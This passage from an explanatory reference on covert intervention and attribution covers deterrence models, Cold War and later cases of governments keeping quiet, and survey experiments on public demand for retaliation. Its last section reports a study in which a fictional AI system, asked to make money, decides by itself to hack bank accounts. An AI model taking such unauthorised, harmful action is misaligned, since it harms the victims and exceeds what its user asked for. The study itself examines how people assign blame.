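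Their result also suggests that silence can do harm that is hard to see in a model with only two players. If a government stops retaliating against one rival, that rival attacks more and draws more of the suspicion, which makes it easier for other attackers to escape blame. Baliga and colleagues similarly criticize the 2018 US strategy, which concentrated on China and Russia, arguing that neglecting other attackers emboldens them and so makes China and Russia less suspect. By the same logic, a tacit bargain between two rivals could encourage other states to attack.

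This applies only when a state stays silent instead of retaliating. The model has no separate act of naming, but a real government can name an attacker and do nothing more, or retaliate in secret without naming anyone.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in attribution reduce the attacks a defender suffers. Reducing false alarms always helps. So does detecting attacks that the defender used to miss, if it identifies the attacker correctly each time, or if its chance of identifying the attacker doesn't depend on whether it detects the attack.

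In these models, missing an attack can be better than detecting it without being sure enough of the culprit to retaliate. Detection without attribution doesn't deter the state that carried out the attack, and it makes the evidence against every other suspect less clear.

Other improvements can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, which uses invented numbers, Iran tries to deter Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran misses a third of each state's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while the Saudi ones look Saudi half the time and Israeli the other half. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. Iran retaliates against whichever state the attack seems to come from.

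Suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but those attacks look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, a Saudi-looking attack is now only 38 per cent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. This lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli from 76 to 62 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating after those attacks too. Both states end up attacking whenever they can, although Iran detects more attacks than before.

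Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States is willing to retaliate when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, even though it may be a false alarm. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, and they find it in a third of the North Korean attacks they detect. Finding the code makes them certain that North Korea was responsible, but an incident without it now looks more like a false alarm than it used to, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

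The defender isn't necessarily worse off overall, because its retaliation becomes more accurate, but it is worse off if each attack does enough damage. These effects depend on attackers knowing that the defender's evidence has improved. An improvement they don't know about can't hurt the defender, which gives a government a reason to hide how well it can attribute attacks. Edwards and colleagues likewise mention that naming an attacker may reveal the victim's technical abilities.

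A defender can do better by committing to a retaliation policy before any attack. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker attacks more under the best such policy than without one. The best policy doesn't always require more retaliation, and it can deter attacks effectively while holding back in doubtful cases. In one example, a defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether its evidence is middling or strong. Under the best policy, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence. Retaliating more often after strong evidence deters so many attacks that middling evidence is now probably a false alarm.

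A defender that can't attribute attacks reliably may also be able to deter them by signaling its ability to retaliate. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models this case and finds that the signals can sometimes deter an attacker even though they are noisy.

### Weighing silence against naming

Neither the blame game nor the model with several suspects has a separate term for escalation, Carson's main concern. The following inequality is this reference's own simple way of including it, and all its numbers are invented. It gives new meanings to some of the letters used above. Silence pays if

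(pN − pS) × E > B + q × L

where

- pN is the chance of escalation after naming the attacker,
- pS is the chance of escalation after silence,
- E is the cost of escalation,
- B is the net benefit of naming, after subtracting costs such as the risk of blaming the wrong party,
- q is the chance that somebody exposes the silence, and
- L is the cost of that exposure.

The left side is the escalation a government can expect to avoid by staying silent. The right side is what it gives up by not naming the attacker, plus the expected harm from getting caught.

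Suppose the chance of escalation is 10 per cent if the state names the attacker and 2 per cent if it stays silent, and escalation would do harm valued at 1,000. Silence then avoids an expected harm of 80, which is the left side. If B is 50, q is 0.3 and L is 60, the right side is 68, so silence is the better choice. If naming carries only a 5 per cent chance of escalation, the left side falls to 30 and the state does better to name the attacker.

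With the other numbers unchanged, the government should stay silent only if naming the attacker carries more than an 8.8 per cent chance of escalation. It would struggle to tell an 8 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one, so two sensible governments in the same position could easily choose differently.

The case for silence depends more on how much naming the attacker raises the chance of war than on how high that chance is. Suppose war would be a loss of 1,000, and is 50 per cent likely after naming and 49 per cent likely after silence. Silence then reduces the expected loss by only 10, so a government can be very frightened of war and still have little reason to keep quiet.

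The chance of exposure also matters. In the original example, silence is no longer worthwhile once that chance exceeds one half. The blame game leaves this out because it assumes the victim is penalized every time it stays silent, although in practice the public can't protest about an attack it hasn't heard of.

### Silence that has to last

The inequality covers a single decision, but the rivals Carson describes have to choose silence month after month. Edwards and colleagues limited their game to one round because the payoffs change between rounds, which would have made a repeated game too hard to analyse. They counted future consequences as part of what a state loses by blaming. A repeated game is easier to analyse if the payoffs stay the same.

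Suppose two rivals keep each other's secrets, and if either exposes the other, both give up restraint for good. Exposure brings a one-time gain g, such as a propaganda success. It costs the exposer the rival's restraint, worth r in every later period. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1. The restraint it would lose is worth r × d next period, r × d² in the period after that, and so on. These add up to r × d/(1 − d), so silence lasts if

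g ≤ r × d/(1 − d)

With g at 30 and r at 10, the threshold for lasting silence is d = 0.75. Silence lasts at d = 0.8, where the rival's future restraint is worth 40, more than g. It doesn't last at d = 0.7, where that restraint is worth only 23.3.

A low d can mean impatience, or doubt that the relationship will continue. A leader who expects to lose office next year may care little about restraint that benefits a successor. The condition must also hold for both governments, so an impatient rival can end the arrangement even if the other government is patient.

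This result depends largely on the threat to end restraint for good. If the injured side resumed its restraint after three periods, the loss from exposure at d = 0.8 would be only about 19.5, less than the gain of 30, so each side would have a reason to expose the other now and then.

### Leaks, divisions and guesses

All of these calculations treat a government as one person with one set of interests. But an intelligence agency may want to protect its sources while prosecutors want an indictment and legislators want revenge, so each would put different numbers into the inequality. If any one of them can tell the press, silence lasts only if every one of them prefers it, even when it is best for the government as a whole. Private security companies can also end the silence, as FireEye did in Germany.

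The inequality also treats exposure as a single risk, but a secret can leak at any time. With a 10 per cent chance of a leak each year, the chance of one within five years is about 41 per cent. Leaks also weaken the repeated bargain. Suppose a leak would end the bargain, and the chance of one is 10 per cent in each period. A government with d = 0.8 should then weight the next period at 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). The rival's future restraint is then worth about 25.7 instead of 40, which is less than the 30 the government would gain by exposing the rival, so the bargain fails.

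The models also leave out private attribution. In the blame game, a victim can blame the attacker publicly or stay silent, but can't complain to the attacker privately first.

Edwards and colleagues count public outcry as a loss, but the public in their model never tries to work out who was responsible. If people guess the culprit correctly, silence may do less to prevent escalation. In the original example, if public suspicion raises pS from 2 to 5 per cent, the left side falls from 80 to 50 and naming becomes the better choice. Carson would expect a smaller effect, because a government that refuses to confirm the public's guess still signals restraint to its rival.

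People can also guess wrong. If they blame a more dangerous country than the real attacker and demand retaliation against it, silence may carry a higher risk of war than naming the attacker would. The left side of the inequality is then negative, and a government that wants to avoid escalation has a reason to name the attacker.

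## Historical cases in which governments knew and kept quiet

The formal models require a figure for how much naming an attacker raises the chance of war, and governments don't record one. The evidence available includes memos, intelligence estimates and what some officials say after they retire. Carson used this kind of evidence to study outside interventions in the wars in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. The Korean War fits the pattern he describes most closely.

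### The air war over Korea

On 1 November 1950, Russians flying swept-wing MiG jets surprised United Nations pilots over the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. American aircraft had dominated the air until then, according to The Washington Times.

Schuessler writes in Goddard's roundtable that the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to Korea for air combat and anti-aircraft duty, and that they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953. They shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, according to Soviet records. Airmen on both sides overcounted their victories, so that figure is best treated as a claim.

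Moscow tried to hide its pilots' involvement. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) repeats a story from Carson's book about an order that Soviet pilots speak over the radio only in Chinese words they had memorised. One veteran recalled that this worked until the first real fight, when the pilots forgot their Chinese and swore in Russian.

According to an account reproduced in RallyPoint's *Korean War*, American radio operators heard Soviet ground controllers using uncoded speech to direct Soviet pilots against American ones. Analysts also studied the call signs and procedures, which can reveal how a force is organised even when nobody can read its messages. This confirmed a suspicion that Russians, rather than Chinese or North Koreans, were running the air defence of North Korea and Manchuria.

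The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the Korean War and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. American intelligence agencies concluded that a "de facto air war" existed between the UN and the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy dates these memos to late 1951 and early 1952, while *Secret Wars* dates the phrase to July 1952. Even if the later date is right, Washington knew of the Soviet involvement for a year before the armistice of July 1953. The CIA's figure is lower than the modern estimate, but the two may not conflict, because Moscow rotated its units and the CIA counted the men in the war at one time.

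The Truman administration kept the Soviet pilots' role in Korea from the public, and some of its officials put their fears in writing. John Davies of the State Department expected Soviet leaders to be wary of sending forces because they would be playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy". Paul Nitze, the department's policy planning director, worried that hawks would push the United States into further military operations in Korea that were not in its interest. Decades later, Nitze said that if officials had disclosed the facts about the pilots, the public would have demanded retaliation, and officials did not want a war with the Soviet Union.

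Nitze, who was there, gives almost exactly the same explanation as Carson, though he was an old man recalling a decision that had turned out well. Papers from the time show that planners feared public anger, which makes his account believable, but the remarks by Davies and Nitze that Preble quotes are not orders to keep a secret.

Officials had other reasons for silence. A State Department memo advised leaving the government free to take limited military action against Soviet forces without a formal declaration of war from Congress. Preble, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as officials evading constitutional limits on their power. The memo is consistent with wanting a limited war, but it also suggests that officials valued freedom to act for its own sake. They probably also wanted to protect their intelligence gathering. Publishing the evidence would have shown Moscow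 that Americans could hear its pilots, who might then have become harder to overhear.

Preble also asks whether Truman and Nitze had to fear the hawks. Less than six months earlier, they had concluded that Korea was not worth a war. Preble thinks that by sending troops anyway, they helped stir up the hawkish feeling that later genuinely worried them.

Carson's article *Facing Off and Saving Face* tests his theory on several interventions in the Korean War, and comparing them is more informative than any single memo. When China joined the war in late 1950, it called its soldiers volunteers. Washington denounced the intervention anyway and pressed the UN General Assembly to condemn China for aggression, which the Assembly did on 1 February 1951. Yet Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots who were also fighting in the war. Carson's theory can explain the difference, since open war with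 the nuclear-armed Soviet Union was the greater danger. But the Soviet role was also easier to hide, because the pilots fought high above territory that few Western journalists could reach, while China had sent a huge army.

The silence ended after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the search for missing American and Russian airmen helped reveal the story. Carson told the University of Chicago that he often sees such delays, and that governments keep many secrets even after five or ten years, when they have almost no relevance.

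### Spain and the "unknown" submarines

When civil war broke out in Spain in July 1936, Germany and Italy helped General Franco's rebels, and the Soviet Union armed the Republican government. All three had promised to stay out under an agreement that Britain and France had arranged and a committee in London supervised. *Appeasement Debased* (2020) describes how Britain pressed European states to remain publicly committed to non-intervention from August 1936 until the war ended in April 1939, long after flagrant violations had destroyed the agreement's credibility. All the governments involved knew about the violations. As evidence against Italy and Germany accumulated, Britain's policy became more controversial, even within its own government.

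Winter-Levy reports that Carson found records showing that Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet operation and adjusted its own to avoid emboldening hawks in France and Britain. This is good evidence that secrecy can help limit a conflict even when a very aggressive government practises it.

The Soviet Union fits this pattern less well. According to *Stalin Spain and the Making of a Warlord* (2023), Stalin himself initiated Soviet covert aid and was ready to break up the Non-Intervention Committee, although some historians have claimed that he held back support for diplomatic reasons. In October 1936 the Soviet representative openly threatened to abandon the agreement unless Germany, Italy and Portugal stopped violating it. Stalin did little to protect his rivals' secrets, though he may still have wanted to avoid a war with Germany.

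The clearest case in the Spanish Civil War of a government quietly declining to name a known attacker happened at sea. In August 1937, Italian submarines began attacking merchant ships bound for Republican ports. The British government knew the submarines were Italian because its codebreakers were reading Italian naval signals. Even after one of the submarines fired a torpedo at a British destroyer, HMS Havock, on the night of 31 August, Britain still spoke publicly of unknown submarines. The Soviet Union, which had lost ships of its own, accused Italy by name on 6 September. Italy cited that accusation as a reason for not attending a conference that Britain and France had called at Nyon, in Switzerland.

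The nine states that met at Nyon agreed on 14 September 1937 to treat the attacks as piracy, but they did not name the attacker. British and French warships would patrol the main shipping routes and sink any submarine that attacked a neutral merchant ship. Within weeks Italy agreed to patrol a zone as well. Its foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, wrote in his diary that his country had gone from suspected pirate to policeman of the Mediterranean.

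Nyon shows that a government can decline to name an attacker and still act forcefully. Because nobody at the conference had accused it, Italy could stop the attacks without admitting that it had started them. Submarine attacks fell sharply, but Italy had already called back most of its submarines before the conference met, so the patrols and the tactful wording don't fully explain the decline. Italy stayed away from the conference because the Soviet Union had accused it, but the accusation did not start a war.

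Germany and Italy ended the wider secrecy themselves once it had served its purpose. Mussolini publicly celebrated his troops' part in Franco's victories while the war continued. In June 1939, two months after the war ended, Hitler reviewed the returning German airmen at a parade in Berlin.

### Vietnam and Laos

In 1962, an international agreement made Laos neutral. North Vietnam kept troops there anyway, mainly to protect its supply route to the south, and denied doing so. From 1964 the United States bombed those troops and the route, and armed a Laotian force to fight them. It admitted only to reconnaissance flights whose escorts might return fire. Officials in Washington and Hanoi knew what the other side was doing, as did the people being bombed, but the American public knew much less.

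Journalists and a Senate subcommittee gradually exposed the American air operations in Laos, and President Nixon publicly acknowledged them on 6 March 1970. In Carson's account, the secrecy was originally meant to keep hawks from demanding a bigger war. That purpose no longer applied by 1970, but many Americans wanted to leave Vietnam by then, and hiding a second war also protected the president from doves. In Goddard's roundtable, Carson compares secrecy to a Swiss army knife because leaders can use it on different political problems. That makes motives harder to infer, since leaders can keep the same secret for a new reason.

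Washington also said little about the foreigners helping North Vietnam. China sent anti-aircraft gunners and engineers, and the Soviet Union sent specialists to work with the missiles it supplied. Carson counts the American leaders' silence as collusion. Reiter warns in the roundtable that, even half a century later, there is no official Soviet account of what the Soviet specialists did and no reliable figure for how many served or died. It isn't clear how much of their work was training Vietnamese missile crews and how much was operating the missiles or flying combat missions themselves. These gaps make it difficult to judge how much Washington was overlooking.

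### Afghanistan, the secret everyone knew

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States supplied weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. According to Preble, American officials feared that the Soviet Union might attack Pakistan if Pakistan's role became public. At first the CIA mostly bought weapons of Soviet design, which fighters could plausibly have captured or obtained elsewhere.

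Moscow publicly accused the United States and Pakistan of this from early in the war, and only those two governments refused to confirm it. Afghanistan is therefore an example of attackers refusing to admit their role, not of a victim declining to name its attacker. It shows that an official denial can last for years, but not that rivals cooperate in keeping quiet.

In March 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 166, which authorised more sophisticated weapons for the Afghan resistance. The aim of American policy changed from harassing the Soviet army to forcing it to leave. Preble notes that the administration still concealed some of its activities to keep the war from growing. The next year the CIA began supplying Stingers, which are shoulder-fired American anti-aircraft missiles. Nobody could mistake them for captured Soviet weapons, so their use exposed American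 involvement before any official acknowledged it. By April 1988, when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw, Secretary of State George Shultz was openly asserting an American right to keep supplying the resistance.

Under Carson's theory, secrecy should loosen as leaders become less afraid of a wider war. But officials had also decided to win, which required a weapon that could shoot down armoured Soviet helicopters. The main purpose of the remaining secrecy can't have been to keep American hawks from finding out, because some of them already knew. Congressman Charlie Wilson, for example, pushed to give the programme more money and better weapons. Concern for Pakistan's safety is a more convincing reason, and that concern was about how Moscow would react, not American voters.

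### Twelve out of sixteen

Schuessler reports that Carson's theory was right about both outcome and process in 12 of the 16 interventions on which Carson tested it. The outcome is what the governments did, such as whether an outside power intervened openly or covertly and whether a rival exposed it, and the process is why they did it. If a state kept quiet to protect its spies, the outcome would match Carson's theory but the process would not, so the case would not count as a success.

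Schuessler doesn't list the other four, although he credits Carson with being open about where his evidence is mixed or weak. The awkward cases reviewers discuss mostly involve Reiter's point that some military tasks need a force too large to hide. The Soviet Union could stay covert in Vietnam because North Vietnam was fighting well enough without a Soviet army in what was largely a guerrilla war. The United States could not have fought covertly in South Vietnam, because only a massive ground force had a chance of winning there. Reiter thinks the foreign powers in Spain cared only moderately about who won, so a limited, deniable effort was enough.

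Reiter's account predicts many of the same outcomes as Carson's. Both predict that small forces will tend to be secret, Carson's because leaders want to limit the war and Reiter's because small forces are the ones that can be kept secret. The accounts differ when a government hides a force it could safely have sent openly, or when a rival discovers the force and decides not to expose it. The second case is the more useful test, because the size of a Soviet air corps does not explain why Americans kept quiet about it.

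The score of 12 also needs a baseline. If nearly all of the 16 interventions were covert, a theory that always predicted secrecy would also get most outcomes right. Requiring the process to fit as well makes the test harder to pass, but Carson judged the process himself, by reading documents and deciding which of several motives mattered most, and he knew what his theory predicted. The 16 cases also aren't independent, because the same leaders made decisions about several interventions in one war and reacted to each other.

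Even deciding what counts as covert takes judgement. Reiter arranges foreign "volunteers" on a scale. The Chinese army in Korea, which was regular troops under another name, is at one end. Germany's force in Spain comes next, since Berlin sponsored it but tried hard to hide it. Spain's Blue Division, which joined the German army on the Eastern Front with less overt support from its own government, is further along. The Americans who went to fight in Spain on their own initiative are at the far end. Someone who drew the line between covert and overt elsewhere on this scale could get a different score.

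Arbitter adds that Carson sets such narrow conditions for his theory that it is hard to prove wrong, and wonders how well the theory would hold up over a longer span of history. It could be tested on two other interventions that Reiter mentions, the large Soviet military effort to help China against Japan in the 1930s and the token force that Norway secretly sent to the Vietnam War.

The available records are also uneven. Carson said in the University of Chicago interview that even in 2020 American documents from the 1980s were difficult to get, and that requests to declassify them succeeded only some of the time. He therefore had much better material on Korea than on the later years in Afghanistan. Dictatorships are even harder to study. Reiter cites research finding that scholars may underestimate how much democracy reduces terrorism, because authoritarian states are better at hiding attacks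 on their soil. Studies of covert war could be biased in the same way.

### The reactor in Syria

On the night of 5 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor in eastern Syria. The next day Syria announced that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions on empty land. A few weeks later President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building. Syria named the attacker but hid that the target was a reactor, so Edwards and colleagues are only partly right when they say that Syria did not acknowledge the attack at first.

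Israel said nothing officially, and its reason is unusually well documented. In his memoir *Decision Points*, President George W. Bush writes that he suggested waiting a while and then revealing the operation to isolate Syria. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted total secrecy to avoid forcing Assad to retaliate. Elliott Abrams, who worked on the Middle East in Bush's White House, gives the same account of Israeli thinking. At a press conference in April 2008, Bush said that early disclosure would have raised the risk of confrontation or retaliation.

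In this case the attacker kept quiet to make restraint easier for the victim, since Assad could more easily ignore the hawks in Damascus if nobody was celebrating the attack. The accounts of this case probably contain the most direct statement by national leaders that silence gives an enemy a way to avoid retaliating, although both American accounts come from people defending a policy they had helped carry out.

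American intelligence officials presented their evidence about the reactor on 24 April 2008. Israel did not officially confirm the strike until 21 March 2018. Syria did not retaliate after either announcement. Perhaps seven months of quiet had let the danger of retaliation pass. But Syria also had its own reasons to do nothing, because its forces were much weaker than Israel's and a louder complaint would have invited questions about what it had been building. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

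### Keeping quiet about broken rules

Governments also keep quiet about rule-breaking when no war is likely. Carnegie and Carson's "The Spotlight's Harsh Glare" (2018) examines such cases, in which Washington withheld nuclear intelligence. Carson told E-International Relations that publicizing a violation can do harm in two ways. It can give other states another reason to think that governments in general are cheating, which Carnegie and Carson call compliance pessimism. The violator's neighbours can also learn more precisely what threatens them, which may prompt them to arm themselves.

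Suppose ten countries have given up nuclear weapons on the understanding that the others will do the same. One of them cheats, and only the United States knows. If it publishes its evidence, the other nine learn that inspectors can be fooled. The two that border the cheat may then start weapons programmes of their own, which would give their neighbours a reason to follow.

Carnegie and Carson argue that the damage exposing a violation does to the rules depends largely on whether the violation can be reversed. If exposure leads a country to close its programme, other states see that the rules work, but if the country already has the weapons and will keep them, they learn that cheating can succeed. Exposing Israel's nuclear programme would have increased confidence in monitoring and allowed other states to shame Israel, but American leaders thought the damage to the rules would outweigh these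 benefits.

This argument seems to explain why Washington disclosed the Syrian reactor in April 2008, though this is an inference. The reactor had already been destroyed, so Washington could reveal a violation that was over. Bush said at the time that he also wanted the disclosure to send a message to North Korea and Iran.

This motive differs from the one in Korea, where officials were signalling restraint to a rival. Israel was a friend of the United States, and American officials worried about how other governments would react. But because Israel was a friend, Washington may simply have been protecting it from embarrassment. Records of officials discussing the spread of nuclear weapons suggest that this wasn't the only reason, though an official who wanted to shield an ally could also have cited that concern because it was more respectable to put in writing.

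### Whether silence kept the wars small

The Korean War did not become a third world war, but neither Washington nor Moscow wanted one, and they had ways to avoid it besides secrecy, including limits on where their aircraft flew. Documents can show that Nitze expected the public to demand retaliation, but not whether it would have done so if the secret had come out.

The nearest substitute is a case in which the silence ended early. Carson's last chapter, *Conclusion*, covers one from the American occupation of Iraq, when Iran secretly supplied weapons to Shia militias that were killing American soldiers. The Bush administration at first concealed Iran's role, then publicised it in 2007. Preble points out that no surge of public support for attacking Iran followed, although Iran shared responsibility for the deaths of at least hundreds of American troops. He thinks this counts against Carson's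 picture of a hawkish public, and that leaders are often more eager to fight than voters. The chapter's abstract calls its findings on Iraq preliminary.

Preble's example is a fair but limited challenge, because a public can be more hawkish in one war than in another. By 2007 most Americans were tired of the war in Iraq, and that weariness competed with anger at Iran. American voters in 1951 had seen China enter a war that their side had seemed about to win.

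Governments also tend to disclose secrets when they think it has become safe, so the calm that follows is weak evidence of what would have happened had they disclosed earlier. Nixon admitted the bombing of Laos when he was withdrawing troops from Vietnam, and the United States revealed the Syrian reactor after months without retaliation. Unplanned exposure is better evidence. The Soviet Union accused Italy in 1937, in the middle of a crisis and against Britain's wishes, and the accusation led to a diplomatic snub.

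The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, whose book Preble also reviews, identified 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Most did not stay secret, but none led to open war between the superpowers, which suggests that covert operations can often be exposed without causing such a war. But few of these operations set American forces directly against Soviet ones, as the air war over Korea did, so they are weak evidence about the danger Nitze had in mind.

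O'Rourke agrees with Carson that covert action can make retaliation less likely, because it avoids openly challenging an adversary's reputation. But she finds that governments often seemed more concerned with their own reputations. Franklin Roosevelt had promised that the United States would be a good neighbour to Latin America, and secrecy let later presidents overthrow governments there without publicly breaking that promise.

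## Survey experiments and crisis exercises on naming an attacker

Nobody knows how Americans would have reacted in 1952 if their government had told them about the Soviet pilots. But Carson's argument about domestic hawks requires that people be more eager to retaliate when they know who attacked, and researchers can test this today by describing a fictional attack to people.

Researchers usually do this with a survey experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read versions of a story that differ in one or two details. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from those details.

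### Certainty about the culprit

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied four features of a fictional attack: whether it was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how quickly the victim identified the attacker, and how certain the victim was. Support for retaliation was high regardless of the damage. Slow or uncertain attribution, which they call covertness, lowered support the most. It also lowered support after physical attacks, so the effect did not arise just because people were more tolerant of cyber attacks.

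This supports Carson's assumption fairly directly. It also suggests that a government can reduce the pressure on itself by delaying an accusation, because a late accusation angers people less than a prompt one. But participants had little information beyond a short government statement, and the accused country did not reply. In a real crisis, people also hear from journalists, security companies and the accused.

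Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, surveyed 2,025 Americans using a discrete-choice design. Each person chooses between options whose features vary at random, and the researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives an example in which intelligence sources might be 70 per cent certain in one scenario that China had attacked the United States, and 40 per cent certain in the other that it was the United Kingdom. The form of retaliation and the chance of escalation also varied. Participants chose whether to retaliate and against whom.

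Respondents supported retaliation less when it was less certain who was behind the attack. Uncertainty reduced support more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival, because people relied on their existing views of the country when the evidence was incomplete. Respondents' political party also mattered.

That is a problem for a government that wants to shield a rival. If officials say they aren't sure whether China was responsible, many people will assume that it was. Vagueness may therefore work worst between rivals, which is the relationship Carson's theory covers. Mentioning no suspect might work better, though people can still come up with their own. A survey experiment about a terrorist attack suggests that they readily do this when their own country is attacked. Anger makes them want someone to blame and makes them more certain who did it than outsiders who have seen the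 same evidence.

When a minister accuses a foreign state, it becomes common knowledge that the government has made the accusation, but people can still disagree about whether it is true. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found more support for retaliation when Democrats and Republicans agreed on who was responsible, and much more when the attack had killed people. Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, studied how endorsements by politicians, intelligence agencies and independent organisations affect confidence in an accusation. They found that Americans were polarised, especially about the threat from Russia in cyberspace.

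The public is also sometimes calmer than its politicians. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had entered US government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds. Members of both parties called for retaliation, but Hedgecock and Sukin surveyed the public and found it highly sceptical of retaliation, as they report in *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* in The National Interest. They contrast this with the public's readiness to retaliate for physical attacks, even hypothetical ones. The case doesn't contradict Carson, because his hawks can be members of Congress as well as ordinary voters, but it shows that the loudest demands may not reflect what most people want.

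### Whether cyber attacks stay in cyberspace

In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects. They called this a firebreak, after the cleared strip of land that stops a forest fire from spreading. Hedgecock and Sukin accept the finding but note that its cause is unclear, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism. Their own results suggest that the doubt and delay that usually come with a cyber attack are part of the cause.

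If the firebreak holds, naming a hacker adds less to the risk of war than naming the pilots in Korea would have, and the case for silence is weaker. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested this on 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In their scenario, an attacker crosses the Somali border and causes casualties among four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker is the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and the attack is either cyber or armed.

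Each cadet then picked one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it used physical force after a cyber attack or targeted a state after an attack by insurgents.

| What the cadets read about | Chose to escalate | Chose to de-escalate |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber attack | 40.7% | 26.1% |
| An armed attack | 5.0% | 43.0% |
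| An attack by the Iranian army | 13.5% | 51.2% |
| An attack by insurgents | 27.5% | 26.1% |

This seems to contradict their earlier study, because the cadets escalated more often after the attacks that were easier to deny. But some of the pattern comes from the list of responses. An armed attack by the Iranian army was already at the top of the scale, so no response to it could count as escalation. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and compare the cadets' answers with random choice. After a cyber attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, against 43 per cent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 per cent did, against 29 per cent expected by chance. The list therefore explains only part of the gap between cyber and armed attacks.

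The escalation was also mild. Of the cadets, 27 per cent wanted a physical attack on Iran when its army attacked, but only 7 per cent did when the attackers were Iranian-sponsored insurgents, although 71 per cent of those who read that version thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. The firebreak between cyber attacks and physical retaliation did not fully hold, since about a third of those who read about a cyber attack wanted to respond with physical force, though mostly against the insurgents.

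The version of the study in which the insurgents have no named sponsor comes closest to a case where the government leaves an attacker's backer unnamed. Of the cadets who read this version, 58 per cent guessed that a state was involved. Of the 245 cadets, 44 suspected Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. But only 8 per cent wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72 per cent preferred to hit the insurgents.

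Naming Iran as the insurgents' sponsor made little difference to the popularity of military retaliation against a state. Sukin and Hedgecock estimate that retaliation was about 32 percentage points less popular when Iran's insurgents attacked than when its army did, and 34 points less popular when the insurgents had no named sponsor. At least in this scenario, withholding Iran's name would have given it almost no extra protection, because using insurgents had already made retaliation much less popular.

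The cadets mostly said they wanted to keep the response in proportion and avoid a wider war. One wrote that the United States couldn't necessarily prove Iran's backing and would seem to be in the wrong if it attacked Iran. This caution is more striking because cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians. But they were students answering a questionnaire about a remote conflict, and they might have responded differently to a larger attack on American soil.

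### Denials in the face of evidence

Carson proposed experiments on open secrets after Reiter asked why a denial should matter if nobody believes it. Researchers have since run such experiments on samples of the American public. Participants read a fictional report that warships had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and that independent observers thought the warships looked Iranian. Half then read that Iran had claimed responsibility, and half that Iran had denied it.

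Among 954 people, the denial lowered the desire for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Support for an airstrike fell by 22 per cent and support for war by 19 per cent. The effect was about 50 per cent larger when the suspect was Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States. Another version included overwhelming evidence against Iran, such as satellite images, eyewitnesses and intelligence from several governments. In that version, the effect shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

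Part of the answer to Reiter is that some people believe the denial, or at least begin to doubt the evidence. In the experiment with 954 people, that doubt accounted for an estimated 32 per cent of the calming effect, and less worry about America's reputation if it did not respond accounted for another 22 per cent. The reputation result fits Carson's idea that leaving an act unacknowledged lets the victim save face.

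Both findings concern attackers who deny responsibility, and Carson's theory also depends on victims keeping quiet. Leaders see the intelligence, so they would have less reason than the public to doubt who was responsible. In an earlier experiment by Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon about an explosion at a NATO base, American support for war or an airstrike did not differ significantly depending on whether Russia admitted or denied responsibility.

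### Whom people blame for harm by an AI system

The suspects in these experiments are states and armed groups, but Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a harmful act by an AI system. In their five studies, somebody hacks bank accounts and customers lose money. Participants rated how far each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less.

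In the basic story, which is close to an unauthorised AI action, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to do so by hacking. The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45.

A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
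|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed whoever had decided to do the harm. When the AI had chosen to hack, blame was almost the same in the version where it had also made the initial decision to gather money, in pursuit of power.

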